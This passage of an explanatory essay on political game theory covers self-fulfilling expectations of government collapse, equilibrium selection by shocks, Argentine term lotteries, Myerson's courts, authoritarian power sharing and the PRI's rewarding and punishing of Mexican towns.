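| Change in popularity per unit of time, if all ministers choose this level | −1 | +1 |

The government falls when its popularity reaches 0, and the terminal payoff is also 0.

In a government that never falls, a minister with a resignation rate of 2 lasts half a unit of time on average, and one with a rate of 1 lasts a whole unit. Low effort is therefore worth 7 × ½ = 3.5 and high effort 4 × 1 = 4, so ministers work hard.

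If the government may fall, a minister's choice of effort depends on V, the value of the rest of her ministerial career. High effort lowers her payoff by 3 per unit of time, but it also lowers her resignation rate by 1, which is worth V to her per unit of time. She works hard if V is at least 3.

Suppose she knows that the government will fall after a further time s. If she makes little effort until then, her career is worth

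V = 3.5 × (1 − e^(−2s)).

Here e^(−2s) is the probability that she is still in post when the government falls, at which point she loses what an everlasting career would have brought her. With 0.5 units of time left, V is about 2.2, which is below the 3 needed for her to work hard. V reaches 3 when s is log(7)/2, or about 0.97. Ministers who know exactly when their government will fall therefore work hard until about 0.97 units before the end and then stop.

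As in the backing game, no single minister can change whether the government survives, so each works only to protect her own job.

### Equilibria when popularity is predictable

Suppose first that only effort affects popularity. A government that starts with a popularity of 1.2 can't fall. Its popularity drops only when ministers make little effort, which they do only in the last 0.97 units of time before they expect it to fall, and in that time it can lose at most 0.97. A prediction that the government will fall would therefore prove false, and the only equilibrium is one in which ministers work hard and the government lasts forever.

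A government that starts with popularity 0.5 has three equilibria. If ministers expect it to last, each values her career at 4 and works, so popularity rises and the government lasts. If they expect it to fall after 0.5 units of time, each values her career at 2.2 and makes little effort, and popularity reaches zero at that time. In the third equilibrium, they expect it to fall after about 1.45 units. They work while the expected fall is more than 0.97 units away, so popularity climbs to 0.97 over the first 0.47 units. Then they stop working, and popularity declines to zero at the time they expected.

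Dewan and Myatt set this rising and falling path aside, first because it is not a Markov equilibrium: ministers work hard at a popularity of 0.7 on the way up but not on the way down. It also implies that a government that starts out more popular falls sooner. One that starts at 0.7 instead of 0.5 reaches its peak earlier, so it lasts about 1.25 units instead of 1.45. Finally, the path is fragile. Ministers are supposed to become pessimistic when popularity peaks at 0.97, but the slightest good luck would push it above 0.97, where only optimism is an equilibrium. Even a suspicion that this might happen would keep them working.

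Even so, many equilibria remain. In a Markov equilibrium of this model, there is a popularity threshold above which ministers work hard and the government survives, and below which they make little effort and it falls. Any threshold from 0 to 0.97 is possible. At a popularity of 0.5, for example, ministers work hard if they believe the threshold is 0.2 and make little effort if they believe it is 0.9, and either belief proves correct. The threshold can't be above 0.97, because a government just below it would have enough time left to make ministers' careers worth more than 3, so they would work hard.

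Ministers in a declining government would each gain if they all worked hard. Dewan and Myatt describe popularity as a common resource that each minister's failures deplete. They compare it with the elephants in a model by Michael Kremer and Charles Morcom. In that model, poachers who expect extinction also expect ivory to become expensive, so they kill more elephants now and store the ivory.

The comparison may be too pessimistic for a cabinet, which has a couple of dozen members who meet regularly. If they all agreed to work, each would have a career worth 4 and would want to keep the agreement. At any popularity above zero, only the optimistic equilibrium passes the test for group deviations from the backing game. Dewan and Myatt say that a finite team of ministers gives similar results, but they do not consider such agreements. Their pessimistic equilibria are more convincing for a large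 administration, or for a cabinet whose members do not trust one another.

### How shocks select one threshold

Real popularity also responds to events that ministers do not control. Suppose that the government is exactly at the threshold, which we can call k, and that new unemployment figures are about to appear. Good and bad news are equally likely. Good news takes the government above the threshold, where a ministerial career is worth 4. Bad news takes it below, where the career is worth 3.5 × (1 − e^(−2k)). At the threshold a minister must be indifferent between working and not working, so the average of these two values must be 3. The value after bad news must then be 2, which gives

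k = log(7/3)/2, or about 0.42.

Other thresholds fail because ministers would not want to follow them. If k were 0.2, the value after bad news would be only 1.15 and the average 2.58, so ministers at or slightly above the threshold would make little effort. If k were 0.8, the average would be 3.40 and ministers slightly below the threshold would work.

This resembles the selection of one equilibrium among the fraud agents, but ministers are uncertain about the future and have no private signals, since everyone sees the government's popularity. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) had already shown that shocks can select a single equilibrium. In its model, workers choose between manufacturing, which becomes more productive as more people join it, and cottage production, which does not. They can switch only occasionally. Suppose manufacturing uses a lot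 of energy, so that at an oil price of $1,000 a barrel cottage production is the better choice whatever other people do.

At $999 there would be two equilibria if the price never changed. But if it fluctuates, a worker knows that it could easily reach $1,000 before she can switch again, and that other workers would then leave manufacturing. She therefore chooses cottage production at $999, which makes it the right choice at $998, and so on. As with private signals in the backing game, repeating this reasoning from both extremes leaves only one equilibrium. The outcome depends only on the oil price and on how many people already work in each sector.

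Frankel and Pauzner identify three properties of the shocks that this argument needs:

- They must be able to reach extreme conditions in which one action is best whatever others do.
- They must be persistent, so that today's price says something about tomorrow's.
- They must be frequent, so that conditions change before people can act again.

Small shocks are enough, and the extreme conditions can be very unlikely.

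### The rigorous version

Dewan and Myatt replace the single piece of news with shocks that never stop. Popularity follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with a drift that depends on ministers' effort and a variance of σ² per unit of time. The value of a career, V, is now a smooth function of popularity that satisfies

u − λV + rV′ + ½σ²V″ = 0,

where u is the minister's payoff, λ her resignation rate and r the drift in popularity, all of which depend on the level of effort. The term λV is her expected loss from a forced resignation. The term rV′ is what she gains or loses as popularity drifts, and the last term is the effect of the shocks on the value of her career.

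The solution has one piece for low effort and another for high effort. It must equal the terminal payoff when popularity is zero and become flat at the highest possible popularity. At the threshold, the two pieces must meet at a value of 3 and have the same slope. Dewan and Myatt prove that only one threshold meets these conditions when the shocks are small enough.

As the shocks shrink, the threshold approaches the point where 3 is a weighted average of the values above and below it. The weight on the higher value is the speed at which popularity rises under high effort divided by the sum of the rising and falling speeds. Both speeds are 1 in the example, so the weights are equal and the informal answer of 0.42 is exact. If popularity rose twice as fast as it fell, the weight on the higher value would be 2/3 and the threshold would be 0.17. Faster growth lowers the threshold because it carries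 the government clear before bad news can push it back. Frankel and Pauzner's workers follow the same rule. If 30% of them are in manufacturing, the sector can grow at a speed proportional to 0.7 or shrink at a speed proportional to 0.3, so the chance that it grows from the dividing line is 70%.

The shocks also rule out equilibria in which ministers respond to past events as well as to current popularity. In any equilibrium, a career is worth at least as much as in the worst Markov equilibrium and no more than in the best one. Since there is only one Markov equilibrium, a career is worth the same in every equilibrium.

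Larger shocks raise the level of popularity a government needs before its ministers work hard. With a variance of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.875, more than twice its value for very small shocks. Even a popular government may have a run of bad luck when shocks are larger, so a ministerial career is worth less at every level of popularity.

The selection argument can also fail when shocks are large. To illustrate, we can solve the example for other variances, keeping maximum popularity at 1.5. With a variance of 0.5, a minister at maximum popularity who expected her colleagues never to work would value her career at 3.01, just enough to make her work. With a variance of 0.55, she would value it at 2.98, which is too little to make her work. High popularity then no longer guarantees effort, so one of Frankel and Pauzner's extreme conditions no longer holds, and "work when popularity is above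 about 0.97" and "never work" are both equilibria. With a variance of 1, "never work" is the only equilibrium. Shocks therefore select a threshold only if they are modest compared with the popularity a government can build up.

### Honeymoons and crises of confidence

Dewan and Myatt simulate one government with a variance of 0.5. Its popularity starts above the threshold of 0.875, and its ministers work hard. About halfway through its life, several small setbacks push its popularity below the threshold. Ministers stop making an effort, and popularity drifts down until the government falls. The same setbacks would have done little harm if its popularity had been far above the threshold.

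In this model, a crisis of confidence is a small loss of popularity that makes ministers give up. The government can still survive if good luck lifts its popularity back over the threshold. Such a crisis can begin without a dramatic cause. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy find the same for recessions, using a model of the economy in which shocks of any size leave a single equilibrium.

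Justin Wolfers found that changes in oil prices, which US governors do not control, affect whether they are re-elected. Dewan and Myatt use their model to suggest that this apparently irrational voting may be partly a response to how politicians behave. If ministers expect voters to punish them for an oil shock, they may neglect their work, and voters then have a real failure to punish.

A honeymoon is a period in which optimism and effort support each other. The model also explains why ministers might work hardest in their first months even if their pay and the rules for dismissing them stay the same. If they expect the government to end on a known date, the value of their careers falls at an increasing rate as that date approaches.

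This decline is weaker if some ministers expect to serve in the next government, as members of a coalition might. These ministers have more to lose from a scandal, so they keep working until the end. With the example's drifts of +1 and −1, pessimism can reduce popularity only if fewer than half the ministers expect to stay on.

### What moves the threshold

Since the selected equilibrium is unique, the model can predict how changes in ministers' circumstances affect their work. The following thresholds apply Dewan and Myatt's formula for very small shocks to variations on their example, as an illustration:

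| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Ministers in post when the government falls receive 1 instead of 0 | 0.26 |
| Payoffs from low and high effort both rise by 1 | 0.14 |
| High effort costs 3.2 instead of 3, because its payoff is 3.8 | 0.68 |
| Popularity rises at 2 instead of 1 when ministers work | 0.17 |
| Popularity falls at 2 instead of 1 when they do not | 1.25 |

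A lower threshold means ministers keep working in less popular governments. Higher pay lowers the threshold because ministers then have more to lose by resigning. For the same reason, ministers work harder if effort becomes more effective at preventing forced resignations.

In the model, a larger terminal payoff, which ministers receive when the government falls, makes the government last longer. It makes ministers care less about the government's survival, but they forfeit it if a scandal forces them out earlier, so it also gives them a stronger reason to avoid one, and this second effect is larger. Dewan and Myatt apply this to the rules on private-sector jobs for former British ministers. Stricter limits would reduce conflicts of interest but might also weaken ministers' incentives at the end of a government. The argument works only if employers turn away disgraced ministers. If everyone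 received the same jobs afterwards, a minister would lose less from a forced resignation and would have less reason to work.

### Governments with fixed terms

In the main model, a government can fall at any moment and never faces an election. Dewan and Myatt also consider a government that serves a fixed term and then needs a certain level of popularity to win another. They assume a minister's career is worth more than 3 if the government is re-elected and less than 3 if it loses.

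Ministers who expect to win work hard throughout the term. Those who expect to lose work hard early, while they still have plenty of time in office to protect, and stop near the end. If defeat leaves them with nothing, they stop 0.97 units before the election, as in the main example.

Suppose the government needs a popularity of 1 on election day and 0.4 units of time remain. If its popularity is above 1.4, it will win even if ministers stop working, so they expect victory and work. If its popularity is below 0.6, it can't reach 1 in time even if they work, so they expect defeat and give up. Between 0.6 and 1.4, victory and defeat are both equilibria. With 0.1 units left, this range shrinks to between 0.9 and 1.1.

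A fixed election date therefore makes some defeats unavoidable, whereas in the main model without shocks, any government that has not yet fallen can survive if its ministers are optimistic. Dewan and Myatt do not add shocks to the fixed-term version, so nothing in it determines whether a government in the middle range wins or loses.

### Evidence from governments

Dewan and Myatt compare 25 European democracies without term limits, using data from 1996 to 2008. Countries where governments lasted longer on average had higher scores on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness. The model predicts this correlation, but it could also arise if competent governments won more elections, or if stable institutions made governments both effective and durable. The comparison does not control for other differences between countries or measure what ministers expected.

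Dewan and Myatt measure expectations using the price of a prediction-market contract that paid 100 points if Labour won the next British general election, so a price of 40 meant roughly a 40% chance. According to the working-paper version, *Dynamic Government Performance* (Dewan and Myatt 2010), the series covers 500 days from 10 May 2007, when Tony Blair announced his departure. Labour's price recovered during Gordon Brown's first hundred days as prime minister, then declined after he decided on 6 October not to call an early election. It dropped again after Labour did badly in local elections on 1 May 2008. Ruth Kelly, the transport secretary, left politics around the end of the 500 days, and other ministers resigned later.

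These events fit the model's account of a crisis of confidence. However, the prices reflect the beliefs of traders, not ministers, and traders may simply have noticed that Labour was becoming less popular. The departures are also weak evidence of how hard the remaining ministers worked. To identify a self-fulfilling expectation, we would need to see ministers become more pessimistic without any bad news about the government's popularity, and then work less. The cancelled election comes closest, since Brown chose to cancel it. But he did so after a successful speech by David Cameron, the Conservative leader, and the decision itself may have damaged Labour's reputation with voters.

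A test would also need a measure of ministers' individual performance. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009) uses calls for a minister's resignation, which are at least observable.

The case of Fianna Fáil, which dominated Irish politics for decades before it collapsed in the 2011 election, is harder to assess. The published article puts the party's popularity at 63% in early 2008, but the working paper says its support had not exceeded 35% in the previous decade. A sudden collapse in 2008 would look as if the party had crossed a threshold, but a long decline would need another explanation.

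### Evidence from Argentine lotteries

The best evidence that a longer time horizon makes politicians work harder comes from lotteries in the Argentine Congress. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) studies the lower house elected in 1983, when Argentina returned to democracy. Half the seats had to come up for election every two years, so a public lottery gave half of the 254 deputies a two-year term and the other half a four-year term. Because the terms were assigned at random, Dal Bó and Rossi could compare the two groups' work over the two years they served together.

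Argentine deputies with four-year terms did more than those with two-year terms, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Deputies with two-year terms had an attendance rate of 50.8% at committee meetings and 79.8% at floor sessions. For those with four-year terms, the rates were 6.3 and 2.5 percentage points higher. These deputies also got nearly twice as many of their bills passed.

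The Senate held a similar lottery in 2001, with terms of two, four or six years for its 71 members. Dal Bó and Rossi grouped the four-year and six-year senators together and found that they introduced 49% more bills than the two-year senators. Dewan and Myatt describe this result as four-year senators outperforming two-year ones, which leaves out the six-year senators. The differences between these groups in attendance and in bills passed were not statistically significant. Dal Bó and Rossi also compared six-year with four-year senators and found that the six-year senators introduced 81% more bills and had 64% more passed.

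Dal Bó and Rossi considered whether demoralisation or campaigning could explain why deputies who drew short terms worked less. These deputies' work did not drop suddenly after the lottery, as it might have if they were demoralised. If they were busy campaigning, the gap should have grown as the election approached and been larger for deputies whose provinces were far from the capital, but neither pattern appeared consistently. Campaigning also can't explain the difference between four-year and six-year senators, since neither group faced an election during the two years studied.

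Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators treat effort as an investment. A bill took an average of 327 days to pass after its introduction, and only 25% of the deputies won re-election, so those with short terms could expect to leave before they saw the benefits of much of their work. Term length mattered less for deputies in safe seats, who could expect to stay either way. Titiunik (2016) notes that three US states have also assigned senators' terms at random, and Dal Bó and Rossi report that her earlier results for Arkansas and Texas were consistent with theirs.

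But a long horizon may also give politicians time to build corrupt relationships. Dewan and Myatt cite a study of Italian towns by Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci, in which longer-serving mayors attracted fewer bidders for public contracts and awarded more of those contracts to local firms.

The lotteries provide strong evidence for one part of Dewan and Myatt's argument, that people work harder when they expect to stay longer. But the motive may be different, since ministers in their model work to avoid being forced out, while the Argentine legislators seem to have worked for rewards that would arrive later. The lotteries also removed the feedback that makes expectations self-fulfilling, because a deputy with a two-year term would serve two years however hard she and her colleagues worked.

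Torun Dewan and Keith Dowding provide separate evidence for another part of the loop. They found that ministerial scandals in Britain lowered the government's approval rating. But there may be only one equilibrium even if effort depends on expected survival and survival depends on effort. The model has several only because low effort turns a rise in popularity into a fall. If popularity in the example grew by 0.2 with low effort, instead of falling by 1, and there were no shocks, an expectation of defeat could never come true. Neither the Argentine lotteries nor the British data measure whether ministers' effort has so large an effect.

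## Supporters who can remove a leader who breaks promises

The election agents in Rundlett and Svolik's model cheat because they expect a reward after victory, but the model does not explain why a victorious incumbent would pay them. A leader needs supporters most before a contest for power. Once he has won, he may be able to govern for years without their help, and their rewards come out of his own income. Supporters who foresee this will not help him win. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can solve this commitment problem by giving his supporters the means to remove him.

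Myerson's model is about contests for power, which he mostly describes as battles. It has no voters, so its results apply only partly to elections.

### The contest and the supporters' pay

An island yields its ruler an income of R per unit of time. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ, and the winner of each battle rules until the next one. A leader with n supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, defeats a rival with m supporters with probability

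p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ).

The exponent s measures how much numbers matter. If s is 1.5, a side with twice as many supporters wins 74% of the time.

Each battle costs a supporter c. If her leader wins, she receives a wage for as long as he rules; if he loses, she gets nothing. At the lowest wage she will accept, the cost of a battle equals the chance of winning multiplied by the value of her position afterwards. Future battles are then worth nothing to her on balance, so the position is worth only the wages she collects before the next one. With δ as the rate at which people discount future income, the lowest acceptable wage is

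Y = c(δ + λ)/p.

In Myerson's numerical example, R = 90, λ = 0.2, δ = 0.05, c = 5 and s = 1.5. If the unit of time is a year, contests come every five years on average. When both sides have 30 supporters, each side wins half the time and the wage is 2.5. A supporter's position is then worth 10 in peacetime, so an even chance of keeping it is worth 5, which just covers the cost c. The leader pays the 30 supporters 75 in total and keeps 15.

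A supporter also has to consider how many others will join. Against a rival with 30 supporters, a leader with only six would win 8% of his battles, and each supporter would want a wage of slightly more than 15. Together, the six wages would exceed the leader's income of 90, so nobody would join him even if he promised to give all of it to his supporters. "None back" is therefore always an equilibrium, as in the backing game, however trustworthy the leader is.

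Myerson also explains why a ruler could govern without his captains between battles. Suppose two peasants arrive at a ripe field. A peasant who claims it alone gains, one who defers gets nothing, and if both claim it they fight and both lose. If everyone expects the ruler's nominee to claim the field, he does and the other defers, without soldiers to enforce this. The ruler can then charge for the nomination. His income depends on being generally recognized as the ruler, so he is tempted to stop paying the people who put him in power.

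### How a court makes promises credible

Whether a leader pays his supporters depends on what happens when he cheats one of them. Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with each supporter separately. A cheated supporter then abandons him, but the others do not find out and continue to serve.

A leader can instead gather his supporters regularly in a court. When he cheats one of them, she complains or stays away, and all of them stop trusting him. In what Myerson calls a weak court, they can only refuse to fight for him against the next challenger. He stops paying them, keeps the full income of 90 until that challenger arrives, and then loses office. This is worth 90/(δ + λ) = 360 to him. In a strong court, the loss of confidence brings an immediate challenge, so he loses office and gets nothing.

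The following figures apply Myerson's formulas to his example, as an illustration, with equal forces on both sides:

| Supporters on each side | Value of office if he pays everyone | If he cheats a weak court | If he cheats a strong court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 433 | 360 | 0 |
| 20 | 267 | 360 | 0 |
| 30 | 100 | 360 | 0 |

A leader with a weak court can credibly promise to pay at most about 14 supporters. With a strong court, he can credibly promise to pay up to 36, at which point their wages use up his entire income.

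An absolute leader can keep only 12 supporters. If each side had 13, he could cheat one of his and save 2.5. His chance of winning the next battle would fall from 50% to 47%, but the value of office would rise from 383 to 385. A court of 13 would prevent this, because if he cheated one supporter he would lose all 13 and be left with 360.

Supporters have no reason to make false complaints. A supporter who is still receiving her wage would lose a position worth 10 if she brought the leader down, so only a supporter he has already cheated loses nothing by complaining. The court also has to monitor whom the leader recruits, because he would never need to pay his old supporters if he could freely replace them with new ones.

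A weak court is least useful when challenges are rare, because the leader can go a long time without needing the supporters he has lost. In the example, with even odds in battle, he can credibly promise at most 40% of income. That would fall to 25% if challengers came a quarter as often. A strong court avoids this problem because it can punish him even if no challenger has arrived.

### What "negotiation-proof" adds

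If every leader on the island were absolute and had 12 supporters, each could keep his promises. But if one of them formed a court and recruited 20 supporters instead, his chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68%, and his expected payoff just before a battle from 200 to about 321. His rivals would have the same reason to expand, so small forces would not last.

Myerson calls an equilibrium negotiation-proof if no leader would want a force of a different size when he could negotiate its size with his supporters just before a contest. In the example, the equilibrium with 30 supporters on each side is negotiation-proof. Against a rival with 30, a leader's payoff before battle is 46.7 with 25 supporters, 50 with 30, and 46.4 with 35. But after winning he would do best with about 23, so without a court he would dismiss some of the supporters who had just fought for him.

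Only a strong court makes a force of 30 credible. Against rivals of that size, an absolute leader or one with a weak court cannot recruit anybody, because any force large enough to be worth joining would be too expensive to keep paying. Myerson proves that this holds generally unless s is below about 0.76. A leader accepts a court that can depose him because he would otherwise have no supporters. Competition determines how many supporters a leader needs, but who becomes the leader still depends on focal points.

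If the court can force the leader to pay 2.5, it might also force him to pay more. Myerson assumes that, before the first battle, the leader can persuade his supporters to expect the arrangement that suits him best. At the other extreme, the supporters might insist on sharing the income equally. Each newcomer would then reduce the existing members' shares, so they would keep the group small. In the example, groups of equals would have 18 members instead of 30.

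Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) point out in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that people who can coordinate to punish a broken promise may also be able to overthrow a leader who has kept his word. In Myerson's model, supporters on the equilibrium path prefer to keep their positions, and challengers always come from outside the court. If a courtier could become the challenger and offer her colleagues better terms, a leader might reasonably prefer a weaker force that he could control.

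### Party leaders and election campaigns

Myerson says that the battles could be elections and the captains could be local organisers who deliver votes. Both the commitment problem and its solution carry over to elections. Organisers do most of their work before polling day, and the winner then controls jobs and contracts for years. A parliamentary party that can replace its leader between elections works like a strong court, while activists whose only sanction is to stay at home during the next campaign are like a weak one. With fixed election dates, activists should have least influence just after a victory and more as the next campaign approaches.

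A ruling party can also protect a leader's supporters by controlling access to government posts. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* describes dictators who give a party this control. Legislatures and courts often cannot restrain a dictator because he appoints their members, but a party that allocates careers may give his allies better guarantees.

The model's formula for winning applies less well to elections, because it depends only on the number of active supporters, while voters also judge an incumbent's record. Democratic laws also limit how much public money a winner can pass to his supporters, so he may be unable to pay them what they want even if he is willing.

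Myerson regards elections as an extension of the court to the whole electorate, but thinks an inner circle remains essential. He argues that a democratic constitution is in danger if its most powerful official is confident that his supporters will still trust him after he openly violates it. Leaders in an old democracy have usually built their following while obeying the constitution, so a violation might alarm even their own supporters. But some leaders in a new democracy have built theirs through violence or corruption, and their supporters would not see further violence or corruption as a sign of betrayal.

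### Boix and Svolik's alternative

In Myerson's model, the threat to the leader comes from a change in what supporters expect of each other. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, agree that dictators share power only if their allies can credibly threaten to rebel. But in an earlier draft, they argue that the threat is credible because of the allies' political opportunities, such as the distribution of power and the rewards of loyalty, rather than beliefs coordinated around a focal point. They accept that shared norms could coordinate a rebellion in principle, but think this is unlikely to be decisive when the stakes are so high.

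Their model begins with the distribution of power. Suppose, for example, that a ruler needs 60% of the power in a country to govern and holds 20% himself. He recruits allies who hold another 40%, leaving 40% outside the government. A challenger also needs 60%, so even with all the power outside the government, he must win over allies who hold 20%, which is half of the allies' power. If the ruler held 30% himself, he would need allies with only 30%, and the challenger would have to win over two-thirds of that.

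A loyal ally receives a benefit b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. A rebel receives what the challenger offers, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. Each ally sees a slightly different private signal of the challenger's offer. The uniform-belief argument from the backing game then applies: at the cutoff, an ally thinks the chance of failure equals the share of allies whom the rebellion needs. If that share is q, allies rebel when the offer exceeds

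q(b + r).

With b = 1 and r = 2, this is 1.5 when the rebellion needs half the allies and 2 when it needs two-thirds. The equilibrium is unique and changes with the balance of power.

Boix and Svolik also give institutions a different purpose from Myerson's court. Only the ruler knows how much there is to share. When he pays his allies nothing, they cannot tell whether he is stealing or the country is in a crisis, so they can deter theft only by threatening to rebel in both cases. A council or legislature that reveals the accounts allows them to rebel only against theft. An honest ruler is then safer in office, so he has more to lose by cheating.

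Their formulas show how much this helps. Suppose, again for illustration, that times are good 80% of the time, the allies' share is 40% of the income in good times, and a rebellion would succeed half the time. Without institutions, the ruler keeps his promises if he values the next period at least 67% as much as the present one. With institutions, 62.5% is enough. If a rebellion would succeed only one time in ten, the thresholds are 91% without institutions and 89% with them. Institutions therefore cannot replace a credible threat of rebellion, and they can become useless if the ruler grows more powerful.

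Myerson could reply that high stakes make expectations more important, because the worse the punishment for joining a failed rebellion, the more each ally needs to know what the others will do. The dispute is also narrower than it appears, because Boix and Svolik remove multiple equilibria only once a rebellion is under way. Their allies consider a challenger's offer only after the ruler has paid them less than he promised. At other times, no ally has a reason to consider an offer if the others do not. The allies therefore still need a shared understanding of when to look for a new leader, much as the members of Myerson's court need one about what counts as cheating.

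The single equilibrium also depends on secrecy. If allies openly discussed a challenger's offer in council, they might share information precise enough to bring back several equilibria, as with attacks on a regime.

### What would separate the two explanations

The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, is Boix and Svolik's main example of an institution that failed when power shifted. Its formal rules hardly changed during the purges of 1936–38, but afterwards Stalin decided who attended, where they met and what they discussed. When illness kept him from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, his colleagues met formally about 40 times a year and restored regular procedures. This is good evidence that written rules alone could not protect Stalin's allies. It is weaker evidence that power mattered and beliefs did not, because the purges also made it dangerous for his colleagues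 to trust one another. Myerson attributes such tyrannies to this kind of suspicion, which prevents supporters from acting together. He regards them as exceptions, because a leader whom people expected to become a tyrant would struggle to recruit supporters.

Boix and Svolik also use data on dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. They expected legislatures to be rarer where the ruler needed fewer allies, for instance because he could control the country's main export. A dictatorship with a highly diversified economy had about a 1 in 8 chance per year of establishing a legislature, compared with 1 in 28 for one with a single export. But oil exports had no statistically significant effect. Legislatures became more common after the Cold War, when many dictators lost foreign support.

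Leaders in dictatorships with legislatures lasted 8.5 years on average, and those in dictatorships without them lasted 6.1. After controlling for income, growth and other factors, Boix and Svolik estimate that a legislature reduced the risk of a coup about eightfold. These results fit their theory, but a legislature could equally work like Myerson's court, where supporters learn that the leader has cheated one of them. Leaders who were already secure may also have been more willing to create a legislature.

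To tell the explanations apart, we would need cases in which beliefs changed while the balance of power stayed the same, or the reverse. Coups come close, since officers often have to choose a side within hours. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that they were much more likely to succeed if the plotters could appear to be in control. According to a review in *Australian Outlook*, Singh argues that successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which would mean that beliefs affect the outcome separately from actual strength.

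But Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often. This could be because a general commands more troops than a captain, which fits Boix and Svolik's argument, or because a general can more easily summon other officers and make a convincing announcement, which fits Myerson's. The most informative test would compare plots with similar troops and commanders where chance, such as a failed radio transmitter, stopped only some of the plotters from announcing that they had won. If the plots without an announcement failed more often, that would favour Myerson. If the number of units on each side predicted the outcome regardless of what officers had heard, that would favour Boix and Svolik.

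### Officials who carry out illegal orders

A leader's supporters can restrain him without deposing him. Rulers need police, soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), ask when these officials will put little effort into illegal orders. If the ruler later loses power, his successors may prosecute or dismiss officials who violated people's rights. Each official's risk depends on her colleagues, because the ruler is more likely to survive and protect them if they all work hard to suppress a protest, for example, than if they work slowly.

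In the numerical example, each official chooses an effort of 2 when she receives a legal order. An illegal order has two stable equilibria:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each official's effort | 1.876 | 0.592 |
| Chance of being held to account | 3% | 84% |

Officials almost ignore the possibility of punishment in the high-effort equilibrium because their own work makes it unlikely. In the low-effort equilibrium, each official limits their effort because the others do.

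The ruler's payoff equals the officials' effort minus the distance between the policy and his favourite policy. Suppose his favourite lies 1 unit beyond the legal limit. If he obeys the law, he gets 2 − 1 = 1. If he breaks it, he gets 1.876 when officials work hard and 0.592 when they do not. He therefore breaks the law when officials work hard despite the breach and obeys it when they would not, although the law and the penalties are the same.

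More generally, this ruler obeys the law if his favourite policy is no more than 0.124 beyond the limit in the high-effort equilibrium, or 1.408 in the low-effort one. Dragu and Polborn attribute the first 0.124 to the penalties and the remaining 1.284 to coordination among officials. But both parts depend on the penalties, because without any risk of punishment, officials would put the same effort into legal and illegal orders.

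Heavier penalties make the ruler more likely to obey the law within either equilibrium. But a ruler who faces light penalties may still obey the law more than one who faces heavy penalties, if the first ruler's officials expect one another to hold back and the second's expect one another to obey the ruler. This makes it difficult to measure the effect of penalties by comparing countries.

Officials can also tolerate small violations and resist large ones. Suppose the legal limit is 1.8, the ruler's favourite policy is 3, and officials work hard on any illegal policy up to 2 but not beyond it. The ruler then chooses 2, which gives him a payoff of 0.876, compared with 0.8 for obeying the law and 0.592 for choosing 3. The effective limit is the one officials expect each other to enforce, even if it differs from the written one. Dragu and Polborn suggest that well-known human rights laws may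 make the written limit a focal point. Their results also hold when officials have different beliefs about the ruler's strength.

Dragu and Polborn illustrate the argument with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force to save their rulers, who fell. Soldiers in Bahrain and Syria did, and their rulers stayed in power longer. The soldiers may have had different amounts to lose, so these cases do not show that similar armies reached different equilibria. Dragu and Polborn note that rulers like to appoint relatives and members of their own ethnic group, who have little reason to refrain from using force because they expect to suffer under a successor whatever they do.

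Elections strengthen this restraint in one respect, because officials in a democracy know that the government may change and that independent courts and a free press may then expose what they did. Harassing the opposition, like election fraud, is therefore hardest to organise when officials expect the incumbent to lose.

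## Mexico under the PRI: towns that voted for a party they disliked

Myerson's captains restrain their leader by threatening to leave him, but a leader can also threaten his supporters. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its forerunners governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. They held regular elections, let other parties compete and changed the president every six years. In *Tragic Brilliance*, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2008) argue that citizens put up with a regime they clearly disapproved of because the party rewarded towns that elected it and punished towns that did not. They call the system tragic because people endured corruption and poor government, and brilliant because the same people kept the party in office.

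### One town's choice

Mexican municipalities raised little of their own money. An essay from the Hoover Institution estimates that 80% of their funds came from higher levels of government, which the PRI controlled. Weingast (2003), in *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style*, describes the resulting game. A town's pivotal voter, whose vote decides the local election, prefers the opposition but also wants the town to have its money. She votes, and the PRI then decides whether to send the town its full share of funds. The two players rank the four possible outcomes differently:

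| Outcome | Voter's ranking | PRI's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition wins, full funds | 1 | 4 |
| PRI wins, full funds | 2 | 1 |
| Opposition wins, reduced funds | 3 | 3 |
| PRI wins, reduced funds | 4 | 2 |

The PRI prefers to send the money if the town elects it and to withhold the money if the town elects the opposition. The voter can foresee this, so she is choosing between her second-ranked outcome, the PRI with the money, and her third, the opposition without it, and she votes for the PRI.

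Let v be the value a voter puts on having the opposition run the town, and L the transfers the town would lose if the opposition won, both in pesos per head. She votes for the PRI if L is greater than v. A town can therefore strongly prefer the opposition and still elect the PRI if the punishment is large enough.

The threat to punish is credible because withholding money costs the PRI nothing and leaves more for other towns. Weingast also assumes that the party did not want a successful opposition government anywhere. The promise to reward loyal towns is harder to explain. Once a town has elected the PRI, the party could keep the money, and a voter who expected reduced funds either way would choose the opposition. Weingast assumes that the PRI prefers to pay because elections recur and a town's future support depends on its reward. Myerson's leader has the same commitment problem with his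 captains.

### Many towns, two equilibria

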